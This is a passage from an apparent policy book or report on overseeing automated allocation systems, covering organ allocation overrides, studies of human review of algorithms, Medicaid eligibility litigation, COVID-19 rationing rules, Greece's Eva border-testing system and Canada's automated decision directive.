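Liver allocation in the US has a more orderly form of override. The computer ranks most adults by a score that uses blood tests to predict their risk of dying without a transplant. The score works badly for some patients, including many with liver cancer, whose blood results may look good while the tumour grows. Their hospital can ask the National Liver Review Board for an exception.

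The board replaced separate regional boards in 2019, partly because a patient's chance of approval had depended on where they lived. Randomly chosen transplant professionals from around the country review each request that does not meet standard criteria. Most adults who receive an exception get a score three points below the median score at which nearby patients have recently had transplants. The hospital has to renew the exception every three months.

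A hospital therefore cannot approve its own request or set the patient's priority score, and the reviewers decide before anyone knows which liver the decision will affect. The reasons are kept on file, so a later committee can notice when hospitals keep requesting the same exception and add it to the formula.

Britain's National Appeals Panel works at an earlier stage. If a patient does not meet the criteria for joining the liver waiting list, the hospital can put the case to the panel, which draws on the country's other transplant centres.

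Neither body could have dealt with a kidney already on ice, because a review takes days. That delay is acceptable when the missing fact concerns the patient and the hospital knows it in advance, but somebody has to act at once when it concerns the organ and emerges at three in the morning. In those cases, a rule written beforehand, like the draft kidney pathway, can largely take the place of the reviewers used for livers.

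### Whether people improve on algorithms

Many laws are based on the assumption that a person who can overrule a system will improve its decisions. Ben Green tested that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made without human involvement, some required officials to keep their discretion, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green compared these requirements with experiments on how people use algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. They often miss a system's errors, and they also override it when it is right.

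Green's second objection is that oversight can make a poor system look safe. Because an official will check the results, an agency may buy software it would otherwise have rejected, and then blame the official when the software fails. He wants agencies to show that a system is suitable and that the proposed oversight works before they use the system.

Pretrial release decisions offer a way to measure the value of overrides. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied an American city where judges saw an algorithm's recommendation and could depart from it. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have misbehaved if released. But cases reached judges roughly at random, so the researchers could compare strict and lenient judges to learn about the defendants whom only the lenient ones released.

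"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion", a study of bail decisions, found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than chance. The remaining 10 percent did better than the algorithm, and seemed to make more use of relevant information it lacked and to react less to dramatic recent events.

A blanket ban on overrides would have improved the average result in that city, but it would also have blocked the best judges' good overrides. An agency could instead give more latitude to people whose past overrides have turned out well. It would need many cases from each person to tell skill from luck.

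Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, found a different result in another American court, where an experiment chose at random whether a judge saw a risk score. Seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate, but following the score alone would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they used different algorithms and different measures of error. They suggest that the value of letting people override a system depends heavily on how good the system is.

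Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analyzed 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was more accurate than the system, and to do worse than the system alone when the system was more accurate.

Human review can increase the number of errors when a system is already accurate. Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer catches 60 percent of its mistakes and wrongly overturns 4 percent of its correct decisions. The reviewer fixes 30 errors but adds 38, so the total rises from 50 to 58. If the system had got 200 cases wrong, the same reviewer would have fixed 120 errors and added 32, reducing the total to 112. As a system improves, its reviewers must therefore wrongly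 overturn a much smaller share of its correct decisions to reduce errors overall.

### Automation bias

People also tend to trust a system's answer over other evidence, which psychologists call automation bias. A reviewer may accept a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured the first kind of mistake in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 percent, so even they were not a reliable check.

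Training doctors to use AI may not solve the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI. Each worked through six cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent for their diagnostic reasoning, against 85 percent for the rest. The trial was small and used written cases, and doctors treating real patients might be more careful or more rushed.

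Automation bias is likely to be worst under compulsory sign-off. An official with 80 outputs to approve in a morning starts from the system's answer, and looking for a reason to depart from it takes longer than agreeing. A surgeon considering an offered organ, by contrast, has to assess it anyway. Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the output should reduce this bias, but it also uses up most of the time the system was supposed to save.

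### What a count of overrides leaves out

Agencies often report how many outputs their staff changed, but this number doesn't show whether the changes improved decisions. Staff may change few outputs because the system is excellent or because nobody is checking it, and they may change many because they are correcting a bad system or spoiling a good one. The reviewer in the example above made 68 changes in 1,000 cases, which would look like vigilance in an annual report even though the changes did more harm than good.

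To judge whether an override helped, we need to know what would have happened without it. The kidney records cannot show this. Guan and colleagues note that the records don't indicate whether an organisation tried and failed to place an unused kidney out of sequence. Suppose organisations offer 100 kidneys out of sequence and place 80. The records would show 80 successes and no failures, even if all 80 kidneys would have found a recipient anyway.

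HRSA's *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report* shows how data on out-of-sequence allocation can exaggerate its success in rescuing organs that would otherwise go unused. For a hypothetical organisation, the report lists 156 organs allocated out of sequence, of which surgeons transplanted 154, with no outcome recorded for the other two. The report includes only organs that some hospital accepted or transplanted, and it states that it therefore understates how many went unused.

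Records may also lack the reasons for an override. Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues (2026), in *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation*, had no standardised data on why kidneys had reached their hospital out of sequence. In Yu and colleagues' data for 2024, the most common reason recorded for refusing a kidney before it was allocated out of sequence was "other".

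Some records are wrong. In December 2025, HRSA told the network about a practice called an open offer, in which a hospital accepts an organ for one patient and then gives it to another. The procurement organisation typically goes back and changes the first patient's "yes" to a "no". The final record shows a refusal that never happened and omits the hospital's decision to switch. HRSA also found answers that had changed from "no" to "yes", or from either to a bypass. The standard data keep only the latest answer, so researchers cannot see these changes.

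An agency can get better evidence on whether overrides improve results if it plans ahead. It could let staff propose overrides but carry out only a randomly chosen half of the borderline ones, then compare the results. Randomising would be hard to justify for a donated kidney that will soon be unusable, but easier for choosing which mothers a health worker should phone. Where it is unacceptable, the agency can at least record the system's original output, the time and reason for the change, and every failed attempt.

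### Compulsory sign-off in Medicare

Medicare's Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model began in January 2026 and was planned to run for six years. It puts unusual financial pressure on compulsory human sign-off. In Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, technology companies use AI and other tools to review requests under traditional, government-run Medicare for certain treatments that the government considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee surgery.

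Under the rules announced before the model began, a doctor can ask for approval in advance or treat the patient first and have a company review the claim before Medicare pays. Software may help with any request, but a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse one. The doctor can resubmit a refused request, and the usual Medicare appeals are available once a claim is denied. The model does not apply to emergency care or to treatment that would be dangerous to delay.

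Requiring a clinician's sign-off only for refusals makes sense if wrongly refusing care is worse than wrongly paying for it. It also concentrates clinicians' time on fewer cases. But the companies that arrange the clinical review also earn a share of the spending their reviews avert.

Suppose the software recommends refusing a $10,000 implant and the company's share would be 10 percent. The company stands to earn $1,000 if the clinician agrees, but if the clinician disagrees, it earns nothing from that request and has probably paid for a longer review. Even without telling clinicians to refuse, a company that sets short review times, or keeps the clinicians who get through the most files, will tend to end up with people who agree with the software. Medicare planned to adjust the companies' payments for the quality of their work, which weakens this incentive but does not remove it.

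A transplant surgeon who refuses an organ is much better placed to check an automated decision than a WISeR reviewer is, because the surgeon knows the patient and will have to treat the consequences. The reviewer sees a file and may never learn what happened to the patient.

Medicare could test whether sign-off works by sending a random sample of requests to clinicians whom the companies do not pay and who cannot see the software's recommendation. If they approved many of the treatments that the companies had refused, the sign-off would be failing, even if a licensed clinician had signed every refusal. The share of recommendations that reviewing clinicians approve is a poor measure, because if they agreed with 98 percent of proposed refusals, the software might be very accurate or the clinicians might be deferring to it. The number of successful appeals is not much better, since many patients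 and doctors give up instead of appealing.

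## Accountability through reasons, appeals and audits

Medicare can demand records from the companies it pays, so it can find out whether the reviewers check refusals or merely sign them. A patient who loses care has no such power. Whether the patient learns the reason and anyone corrects a mistake depends on who must explain the decision and what happens if the explanation is poor.

### An actor, a forum and possible consequences

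Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These range from a court order to bad publicity, but some consequence has to be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information.

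The actor in this definition must be a person or an organisation, not the allocator, because software has nothing to lose if a forum rejects its explanation. It can be hard to say which person or organisation should answer for the result, since a committee may have chosen the weights, a contractor written the code and a clerk entered the data. Bovens discusses this as the "problem of many hands" and notes that courts often avoid it by holding the whole organisation answerable.

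Transparency helps people hold decision-makers to account, but it does not oblige anyone to answer their questions. The US transplant network publishes the weights in its lung allocation score, but it did not answer a patients' charity that asked why the board had changed them.

Unlike consultation and approval, accountability also applies after a decision is made. In 2018, Missouri's Medicaid agency published a draft formula for deciding who qualified for home care. Advocates and care providers audited it with Upturn, an American non-profit, and projected that more than half of the people then receiving care would lose it. *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare* (Osman, Paul and Weil, 2025) reports that the final version removed far fewer. The audit probably protected more people than a later lawsuit could have. But some long-time recipients still lost their care, and the consultation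 gave them no way to demand an explanation.

### What the duty to give reasons demands of a formula

American courts can set aside a federal agency's action if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court said that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice, a requirement lawyers call reasoned decision-making. An agency fails this requirement if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem or gives an explanation that the evidence contradicts.

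The case concerned a rule that new cars must have airbags or automatic seat belts. The road safety agency dropped the rule because manufacturers planned to fit belts that drivers could easily detach. The Court found this arbitrary because the agency had not considered requiring airbags instead. Under an older decision, *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), an agency must also defend its action with the reasons it gave at the time, and its lawyers cannot supply better ones in court.

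To account for an allocation formula, an agency must explain why each factor is in the score, what evidence connects each proxy to its aim, and why it rejected the obvious alternatives. If it raises the points for distance from 10 to 15, it needs a reason beyond a majority vote, though it does not have to prove that 15 is better than 14.

Courts apply the same test to predictions, though they usually defer to agencies on technical matters. In *Appalachian Power Co. v. EPA* (2001), a federal appeals court reviewed pollution limits based on a forecast of how much fuel power plants would use by 2007. Plants in some states had already exceeded the forecast, and the court sent the matter back because the EPA had not explained why it still trusted its figures. A health agency would face the same objection if it kept using a survival model after its own records contradicted the model's predictions.

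A learning system makes it harder for an agency to meet its duty to give reasons. Officials can explain why they chose an objective, data and ways of testing the system. But if the system that divides infection tests between two towns also sets the weight given to fair coverage relative to finding infections, no official has a reason to offer for that balance. Officials could say that the split finds the most infections, but that addresses only one of the two aims, and a court could well conclude that the agency had ignored an important part of the problem.

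The duty binds federal agencies, and states have their own versions. It is less clear how far the duty reaches a private body such as the transplant network. The duty concerns the rule more than the individual result, so an agency can give excellent reasons for a formula without telling a particular patient why her hours of care fell. To get that explanation, patients rely mainly on due process, which requires a state to give reasons when it takes away a benefit such as Medicaid.

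### Home-care hours in Arkansas and Idaho

Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, used to get 56 hours of paid care a week from his parents, based on a nurse's assessment. When Arkansas replaced the nurses' judgement with software, his hours fell to 32, although his condition had not changed. Brown, Richardson and colleagues report in *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* that he and his family began to consider a nursing home. Nearly half of the people in the programme lost hours, according to Osman and colleagues.

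The lawsuits revealed that the software mishandled some conditions, including cerebral palsy. But a state judge barred Arkansas from using it in 2018 mainly because officials had not properly disclosed that an algorithm would decide people's hours of care. State law required them to notify the public of such a change and invite comments. The ruling stopped the cuts but did not establish how much care anyone should get. Arkansas moved to a different computerised assessment in 2019.

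From 2011, assessors in Idaho scored how much help each disabled person needed with tasks such as eating and dressing, then entered the scores into a program that calculated a budget for the person's care. Managers could raise the budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, and nobody had defined that phrase. People began calling the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho to ask why their budgets had fallen. The resulting class action covered more than 4,000 people and led to an examination of the tool itself.

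In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge found that Idaho had built the tool from a small, unrepresentative dataset. Copying so many figures by hand made errors likely. Officials knew that the tool needed adjusting every year to reflect current costs but had not adjusted it, and they had no process for checking whether the budgets met people's needs. They also withheld the assessment form from the people it described. The judge held that the state had violated due process. Idaho later agreed in a settlement to develop a new system, but Brown and colleagues described the litigation as ongoing several years after the ruling.

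The Idaho ruling protects patients more than the Arkansas ruling because a state that loses on Idaho's grounds has to show that its budgets bear some relation to what people need. On the grounds used in Arkansas, a losing state can publish the same tool, wait for comments and adopt it again.

### Tennessee's eligibility system

Tennessee's Medicaid programme, TennCare, covers about 1.7 million people and has to recheck most members' eligibility every year. Since 2019 it has used the Tennessee Eligibility Determination System (TEDS), which the consultancy Deloitte built and maintains. TEDS collects data from state and federal agencies, applies a large set of if-then rules and can approve or end coverage without human involvement. It also assembles the letters notifying people of the decision.

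TEDS is a fixed formula, and the law usually gives one right answer about whether a person qualifies, so its mistakes were not exercises of discretion. After a five-day trial, the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) described many of them. TEDS did not reliably load the markers for certain disability categories that have more generous income rules. It put Michael Hill in the wrong category, counted too much of his income and began to end his coverage. It also merged DiJuana Davis's family with another family that had the same case number in an older system, and sent her mail to the wrong address. When she did not reply, she and her five children lost their coverage, and she could not have an operation that TennCare had already approved.

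The termination letters made such mistakes hard to contest. Until December 2022, they cited a 95-page collection of rules instead of the rule that applied, and more than 179,000 people received such a letter. TennCare's director of member services admitted that federal law required a specific citation, but said other changes to the system had seemed more urgent.

Carlissa Caudill's case shows how a poor explanation of a decision can defeat an appeal. Caudill has severe lung disease and received a federal disability payment that automatically qualified her for TennCare coverage. In 2019 TennCare told her only that she was not in a group it covered. When she appealed, it asked her to identify its mistake, then closed the appeal because she had not given it enough facts. She went without coverage for two months and avoided treatment her doctor had ordered.

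The court held that the letters and the barriers to hearings violated due process. It also held that TennCare had broken the Medicaid Act, and had violated the Americans with Disabilities Act by failing to consider disability categories properly. The plaintiffs lost on some points, including their claim that the state gave disabled people too little in-person help. The court refused to let TennCare blame its software or staff, whose mistakes were "ultimately TennCare's errors and mistakes" (quoted in Grusin and Edwards, 2024, *Case Explainer*). Grusin and Edwards's organisation, the National Health Law Program, helped to bring the case.

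TennCare changed its letters while the case was under way. According to Tennessee Justice Center's *A.M.C. v. Smith, Middle District of Tennessee*, the court then ordered the two sides to negotiate further remedies, with a hearing to follow if they failed. In September 2024 the court confirmed that its opinion was not final and could not be appealed (US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment*, 2024). By early December 2026, more than six years after the plaintiffs sued, no ruling on remedies appeared to be public.

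### Winning an appeal without changing the algorithm

Osman and colleagues argue that winning an appeal over home care doesn't change the algorithm, so the next person has to contest the same problem. They oppose this use of automation altogether, but the Tennessee record supports much of their argument. TennCare knew that TEDS had put some people in the wrong households but could not tell which ones, so it relied on those people to appeal or apply again.

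Even people who won faced further mistakes. TennCare finally placed Hill in the right category in April 2020, but the next year it wrongly stopped paying his Medicare premiums. Curtis Amos, who was paralysed in a car accident, needs 11 hours of nursing a day. In May 2023 TennCare told him that his coverage would end, then reversed the decision. It made the same mistake in June and corrected it again. In August a staff member ended his coverage without telling him.

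However, the argument is too strong as a general rule. The experiences of Caudill and others led TennCare to change its process in 2020. When people appeared to have lost the federal disability payment, TennCare began asking the Social Security Administration to confirm the loss before refusing them coverage. This protected people who had never appealed, but TennCare chose to make the change. An appeal usually settles one person's benefits, and an agency can often restore them more cheaply than it can repair the software.

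A class action can address the common cause of many errors. The Tennessee class included nearly everyone who had lost coverage since March 2019, whether or not they had appealed. Lawyers can demand internal documents, and a judge can order a change to the system. The main drawbacks are delay and a shortage of lawyers. Osman and colleagues point out that many organisations offering free legal help are not allowed to bring class actions.

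A legislature could instead require an agency that loses an appeal to find the cause of the error, look for others the error affected and correct their cases by a fixed date. In Tennessee, one successful appeal over a missing disability marker would have triggered a search of every termination in that category. The same requirement would make the appeals proposed in the British liver review more useful to patients who never file one.

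Some errors are isolated, as when a TennCare employee looked for a marker in only one place, so searching thousands of files after every successful appeal would waste the agency's money. The agency could first record whether the error came from the rules, the data or a person's work. The deadline would also have to apply to the contractor. *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions and Take Years* (Liss and Pradhan, 2024) describes states waiting for Deloitte to repair their systems while people risk losing health care and food aid.

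### What a group-level audit can find

An audit can test how a system treats a whole group, including people who never complain. Suppose an agency rechecks eligibility for 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 belong to disability categories. The software wrongly ends coverage for 2 percent of the larger group and 12 percent of the smaller one.

| | Other categories | Disability categories |
|---|---|---|
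| People rechecked | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongful terminations | 180 | 120 |
| Successful appeals, if one in ten of those people appeals | 18 | 12 |
| Errors expected when auditors review 200 random cases | 4 | 24 |

The appeals office sees 30 mistakes, most of them outside the disability categories, and each looks like an isolated error. Another 270 people have lost coverage but not appealed. The auditors find 4 errors in one sample and 24 in the other. A gap that large would very rarely occur by chance, so they know where to look for a fault in the software.

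An agency could also notice the problem by comparing the number of appeals per person in each group, but only if both groups were about equally likely to appeal. If people in the disability categories were one-sixth as likely to appeal, perhaps because they were ill or needed help with the forms, both groups would have the same rate of successful appeals and the figures would not show the fault.

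An audit can confirm errors because someone establishes the right answer for each sampled case. Group figures alone can only give reason to suspect them. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) reports that UnitedHealthcare refused 12.6 percent of requests for care in skilled nursing facilities in 2022. No patient's appeal could have revealed that rate, but the rate does not show how many refusals were wrong.

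Auditors can also run the same hypothetical person through several systems. Osman and colleagues did this with five states' home-care formulas and got significantly different results, although all five formulas were meant to apply the same federal requirement. At least some of the differences reflect choices. Minutes from Nebraska show consultants offering to adjust the state's formula so that fewer current recipients would qualify.

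Outsiders can rarely carry out such tests. The researchers requested records from all 50 states, received documents from fewer than half and obtained the algorithms of only five. Four states refused, explicitly citing the vendors' commercial interests. Even a good audit only provides information unless someone has to respond to it, so an auditor who reports to a legislature or a court is more useful than one who reports to the agency's own managers.

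### The UnitedHealth order

The class action over UnitedHealth's software shows how much a court can make a company disclose and how the legal claim limits that disclosure. The plaintiffs claim that the program, nH Predict, ended patients' coverage for nursing care. The company denies this, and told Becker's Hospital Review that doctors make the decisions and the tool only helps guide patients' recovery.

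The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (March 2026) requires the company to hand over documents that analyse or discuss the program, nH Predict, including those of the company's internal AI review board. The company must also produce performance reviews of the staff who recommended care, and name those involved in ending coverage for 300 patients. The order does not mention error rates, although the Petrie-Flom Center describes it as requiring their disclosure. If the company has calculated an error rate, the document containing it would probably fall within the order. But the judge refused to make the company produce the program's data, rules or source code, so the plaintiffs cannot test the program themselves.

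The judge set that limit because federal law had displaced several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims, and the surviving ones rest on the company's promise, in its insurance documents, that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. The court therefore has to find out who made the decisions. The company could have broken its promise even if its program was wholly accurate, and a company that had made no such promise might have escaped this claim with a much worse program.

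The documents initially go to the plaintiffs' lawyers, not to the public. The case had still not gone to trial in the autumn, when the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended the plaintiffs' deadline for naming expert witnesses to 14 October.

### Scores for scarce COVID-19 treatments

Utah was among the states that published rules for rationing COVID-19 treatments. Its points system gave patients two points for being non-white or Hispanic, more than it gave for congestive heart failure. In December 2021, New York told doctors to count non-white race or Hispanic ethnicity as a risk factor, because long-standing inequalities had raised those groups' risk of severe illness.

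The Petrie-Flom Center is right that explicit rules are open to challenge, at least in that people can see them. Anyone could read Utah's point system, see that race counted and ask the health department to justify it. The department could cite higher rates of severe illness in some racial groups, and critics could answer that race was a crude proxy for the conditions that caused those rates. Utah removed the race points in January 2022 after a conservative legal group threatened to sue, and no court appears to have ruled on them.

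The suits against New York ended without a ruling on whether the policy was lawful. One federal judge dismissed a suit by two New York City residents, and another dismissed a proposed class action by William Jacobson, a law professor. Both held that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not shown an actual or imminent injury of their own. The two residents were not ill, and no doctor had refused them treatment. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case, and in June 2023 the Supreme Court declined to hear it. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, wrote that any government that rationed treatment by race again should expect prompt review.

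The rule on standing is especially awkward for urgent treatments. Patients have to start the antiviral pills within five days of their first symptoms. Someone who sues while healthy is too early to have standing, and someone who waits until they are sick has almost no time to sue before the treatment stops being useful. Publishing a formula lets people see its flaws but does not guarantee that a court will hear their challenge.

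### Whether discretion reduces accountability

People often defend formulas on the grounds that officials with more discretion are less accountable. The argument has five steps:

1. A forum holds an actor to account by comparing its conduct with a standard.
2. An actor has discretion when the standard permits several outcomes.
3. The more outcomes the standard permits, the fewer decisions the forum can condemn.
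4. A fixed formula permits only one outcome in each case.
5. Replacing an official's discretion with a formula therefore increases accountability.

The third step leaves out the duty to give reasons. The road safety agency in *State Farm* could lawfully have chosen among several rules, but the Supreme Court still set its decision aside because the agency had not explained it adequately. A forum can assess a discretionary decision by judging the quality of the argument for it, although this is harder than checking a result against a table.

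A formula makes it easy to check whether staff applied it correctly, but that check doesn't show whether the formula uses the right factors and weights. The people who chose them may never have to defend their choices to anyone.

In Arkansas, an explicit rule was harder to hold to account than an official. A nurse who awarded Ledgerwood 56 hours could explain what she had seen, and he could tell her what she had missed. The software's rules were fixed, but state officials could not explain them, which was Calo and Citron's objection. New Jersey may have a similar problem. According to the ACLU of New Jersey, the state sets care budgets for thousands of adults with developmental disabilities using a formula that it keeps from the public. Families there could have no way to dispute the formula, even if it is perfectly consistent.

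Utah's explicit rule was easier to hold to account than doctors' individual judgment would have been. If the state had simply asked each doctor to treat the patients at highest risk, some might have quietly given extra weight to race. Each patient would have known about only one doctor's decision, and nobody could have shown a pattern without auditing hundreds of them. Because the state published its point system, the weight given to race was visible at once, and the health department had to defend it or withdraw it.

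Arkansas and Utah both used fixed rules, so differences in discretion cannot explain why Utah's officials could answer for their formula and Arkansas's could not. Utah's list of points was short enough for critics to read and officials to explain. In Arkansas, patients needed a lawsuit to learn how the state had calculated their hours of care.

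## Setting limits on the authority granted

Courts and auditors can judge an allocation only after it is made, but a law can limit an automated allocator in advance by letting it make some choices and reserving others for people. The right limits depend partly on how much harm an error would do before anyone noticed it. In 2020 Greece gave a learning system wide authority at its borders and had good reasons to think this was safe.

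### Testing travellers in Greece

In the summer of 2020, Greece could test only about one in six arriving households for COVID-19. From 6 August until the end of October, a system called Eva chose which travellers to test at all 40 points of entry. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues describe these choices as entirely algorithmic in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*.

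Travellers filled in a form at least 24 hours before they arrived, giving their country, region, age group and gender. Eva grouped them into types and estimated the infection rate of each type from recent test results. It could have used age and gender to define the types, but that summer only country and region proved useful.

Only about two tests in 1,000 were positive, and few travellers came from some countries, so a country's raw results could be misleading. Eva therefore moved each estimate towards the average for all types, and moved it further when there were fewer tests. Suppose the average is 2 infections per 1,000 travellers and counts for as much as 400 tests. A country with one positive result in 100 tests has a raw rate of 10 per 1,000, but its estimate is (400 × 2 + 100 × 10)/500, or 3.6. With 100 positives in 10,000 tests, the raw rate is the same, but the estimate would be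 about 9.7.

Eva allocated most tests to the types with the highest estimated rates, and some to types with little data. Without those exploratory tests, it could have missed a sudden rise in a country that had looked safe. Laboratories took a day or two to return results, and a simpler method would have kept testing the same uncertain countries in the meantime. Eva avoided this by accounting for the information expected from tests already under way.

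Health officials set the number of tests available at each point of entry, and Eva could not exceed it. At the height of the season, Eva allocated about 5,400 tests a day.

Bastani and colleagues estimate that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers in August and September as random testing would have. The ratio fell to 1.36 in October, when fewer people arrived and Greece could test a larger share of them. At the height of the season, Eva also found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infected travellers as Greece would have found by targeting countries according to their published cases, deaths or rates of positive tests.

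The team that built Eva produced these estimates, but its method is reasonable. The researchers knew how likely Eva was to test each type of traveller, so they could adjust the real results to represent random testing. For instance, if Eva tested a type twice as often as random testing would have, each infection found in that type counts as half.

### Why the risk was acceptable

Eva was meant to find as many infected travellers as possible over the season, a narrow aim that officials could measure. The exploratory tests served that aim too, because they helped Eva find more infections later. Because this was the only standard, Eva did not have to decide how much fairness counted, as the system dividing tests between two towns might.

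Quick feedback also limited the damage from a wrong estimate. Eva could correct its estimate for a country within days, whereas British liver patients with cancer waited years for a new score. But test results could correct only Eva's predictions, and could not have shown that officials had left something out of the goal they set for it.

A single error also did little harm. A traveller whom Eva tested unnecessarily had a swab and a day or two of self-isolation. Missing an infected traveller was worse, since that person could infect others, but most households entered untested whatever Eva did. If two tests in 1,000 were positive, Eva found about 11 infected travellers a day, and random testing would have found about six. Errors that Eva repeated, such as underestimating the risk from a whole country, could do more harm.

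Greece had officials, rather than Eva alone, decide where its aims conflicted. Officials could put a country on a "grey list", which meant its travellers needed a negative test before they left home. This kept out infected people but cut travel from the country by about 39 percent. Eva suggested countries for the list, and the government's COVID-19 taskforce and the prime minister's office made the decision. In theory they could have given Eva a cut-off to apply, but they found it hard to specify one and wanted to consider other factors.

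Officials were just as reluctant to say how much money they would spend to find one more infection. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues report in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions* that they instead showed officials several possible laboratory networks, with the number of infections each was expected to find and the transport routes it would need, and let the officials choose.

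Officials could also understand Eva's estimates well enough to question them. The researchers tested a more opaque machine-learning method by adding one invented positive result from one country to more than 67,000 real records. Estimates for other countries fell by as much as 81 percent and rose by as much as 504 percent, while Eva's simpler estimates were much more stable. The country whose estimate fell by 81 percent had been risky enough to prompt talks about travel restrictions, and a taskforce using the opaque method could have dropped those talks because of one unrelated test.

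### Dividing the supply instead of weighting the aims

Before the pandemic, task forces in New York and Minnesota planned how to ration ventilators in an emergency. Their main aim was to save the most lives, but they also wanted to favour essential workers, such as nurses, who could go on to save others. Sönmez (2024) recounts in *Minimalist Market Design* that they considered giving these workers extra priority points. In a severe shortage, however, the points could have sent every ventilator to essential workers and left none for children or anyone else, so both task forces gave up on favouring essential workers.

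In April 2020, the economists Parag Pathak, Tayfun Sönmez, Utku Ünver and Bumin Yenmez proposed a reserve system, in which an agency divides the supply into categories and ranks patients separately for each one. For example, it could allocate most ventilators by patients' chance of survival and give essential workers priority for the rest. Nobody would then have to decide how many points a patient's job should count for relative to their medical condition.

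Massachusetts recommended such a system for antibody treatments in November 2020. The system made 80 percent of the treatments available to everyone eligible and reserved 20 percent for people in disadvantaged or hard-hit areas. In both categories, people who were severely obese or at least 65 came first, and a lottery decided the order among people with equal priority.

Suppose a clinic has 10 doses and has ranked 20 patients to receive them. Eight of the patients live in hard-hit areas, and they rank 3, 7, 11, 14, 16, 17, 19 and 20.

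| Method | Patients who get a dose | Doses for hard-hit areas |
|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 1 to 10 | 2 |
| Eight open doses, then two reserved | 1 to 8, 11 and 14 | 4 |
| Two reserved doses, then eight open | 1 to 10 | 2 |
| Bonus points that put hard-hit areas first | 1, 2, 3, 7, 11, 14, 16, 17, 19 and 20 | 8 |

Massachusetts allocated the open doses first. In the example, this order gives patients 3 and 7 open doses, and the two reserved doses go to patients 11 and 14 instead of 9 and 10. If the clinic allocates the reserved doses first, patients 3 and 7 take them and the reserve changes nothing. A 10 percent reserve filled last would give hard-hit areas three doses, one more than a 20 percent reserve filled first. Boston's schools reserved places for years without realising how much this order mattered.

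Bonus points could help hard-hit areas more, but their effect depends on who needs treatment that day. If the clinic had only eight doses, the bonus in the table would give all of them to people from hard-hit areas. A reserve prevents one aim from crowding out another in this way.

Someone still has to choose the size of the reserve, and choosing 20 percent is as much a value judgement as choosing a weight in a score. The British liver scheme involved a similar choice, setting aside a share of livers for patients whose suffering a survival score doesn't reflect. A share is easier to debate than a weight because people can see roughly what effect it will have, but it responds less to changes in need. If infections fell sharply in the areas the reserve covers, the clinic would still offer the reserved doses there first.

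Reserves spread quickly once vaccines arrived. Tennessee adopted one in October 2020, and by May 2021 at least 12 states and several large cities had one. California reserved 40 percent of its vaccines for the most disadvantaged quarter of its communities. Richmond and Henrico in Virginia set aside half of their vaccines for people aged 65 and over, 23 percent for front-line workers, 23 percent for younger adults with other illnesses, and the rest mainly for people in shared accommodation such as care homes. They also gave Black, Hispanic and Native American residents higher priority within the three largest categories, which raises the same legal question as Utah's points for race.

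Massachusetts did not adopt the system for ventilators. There is also less evidence that reserves helped than one might expect from the list of adopters. Sönmez, who helped design several of the reserves, cites a report from one Massachusetts hospital group that its reserve increased disadvantaged patients' access to antibody treatments.

### Canada's impact levels

A government with hundreds of systems cannot easily design a separate limit for each. Canada instead sorts its federal systems into four levels by how much harm they could do. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, Level I decisions usually have brief, reversible effects, and Level IV decisions usually have irreversible ones.

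A system may make decisions without a person at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. A department also needs approval from its most senior official to run a Level III system, and from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, to run a Level IV system. The Secretariat proposed amendments in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), so the current wording may differ in detail.

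Canada's rules on automated decisions cover simple if-then programs as well as AI. They also apply when an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A department therefore cannot avoid them by having someone sign decisions drafted by a computer, as a Finnish agency could. If a department uses a supplier's software, the government must keep the right to inspect and test it.

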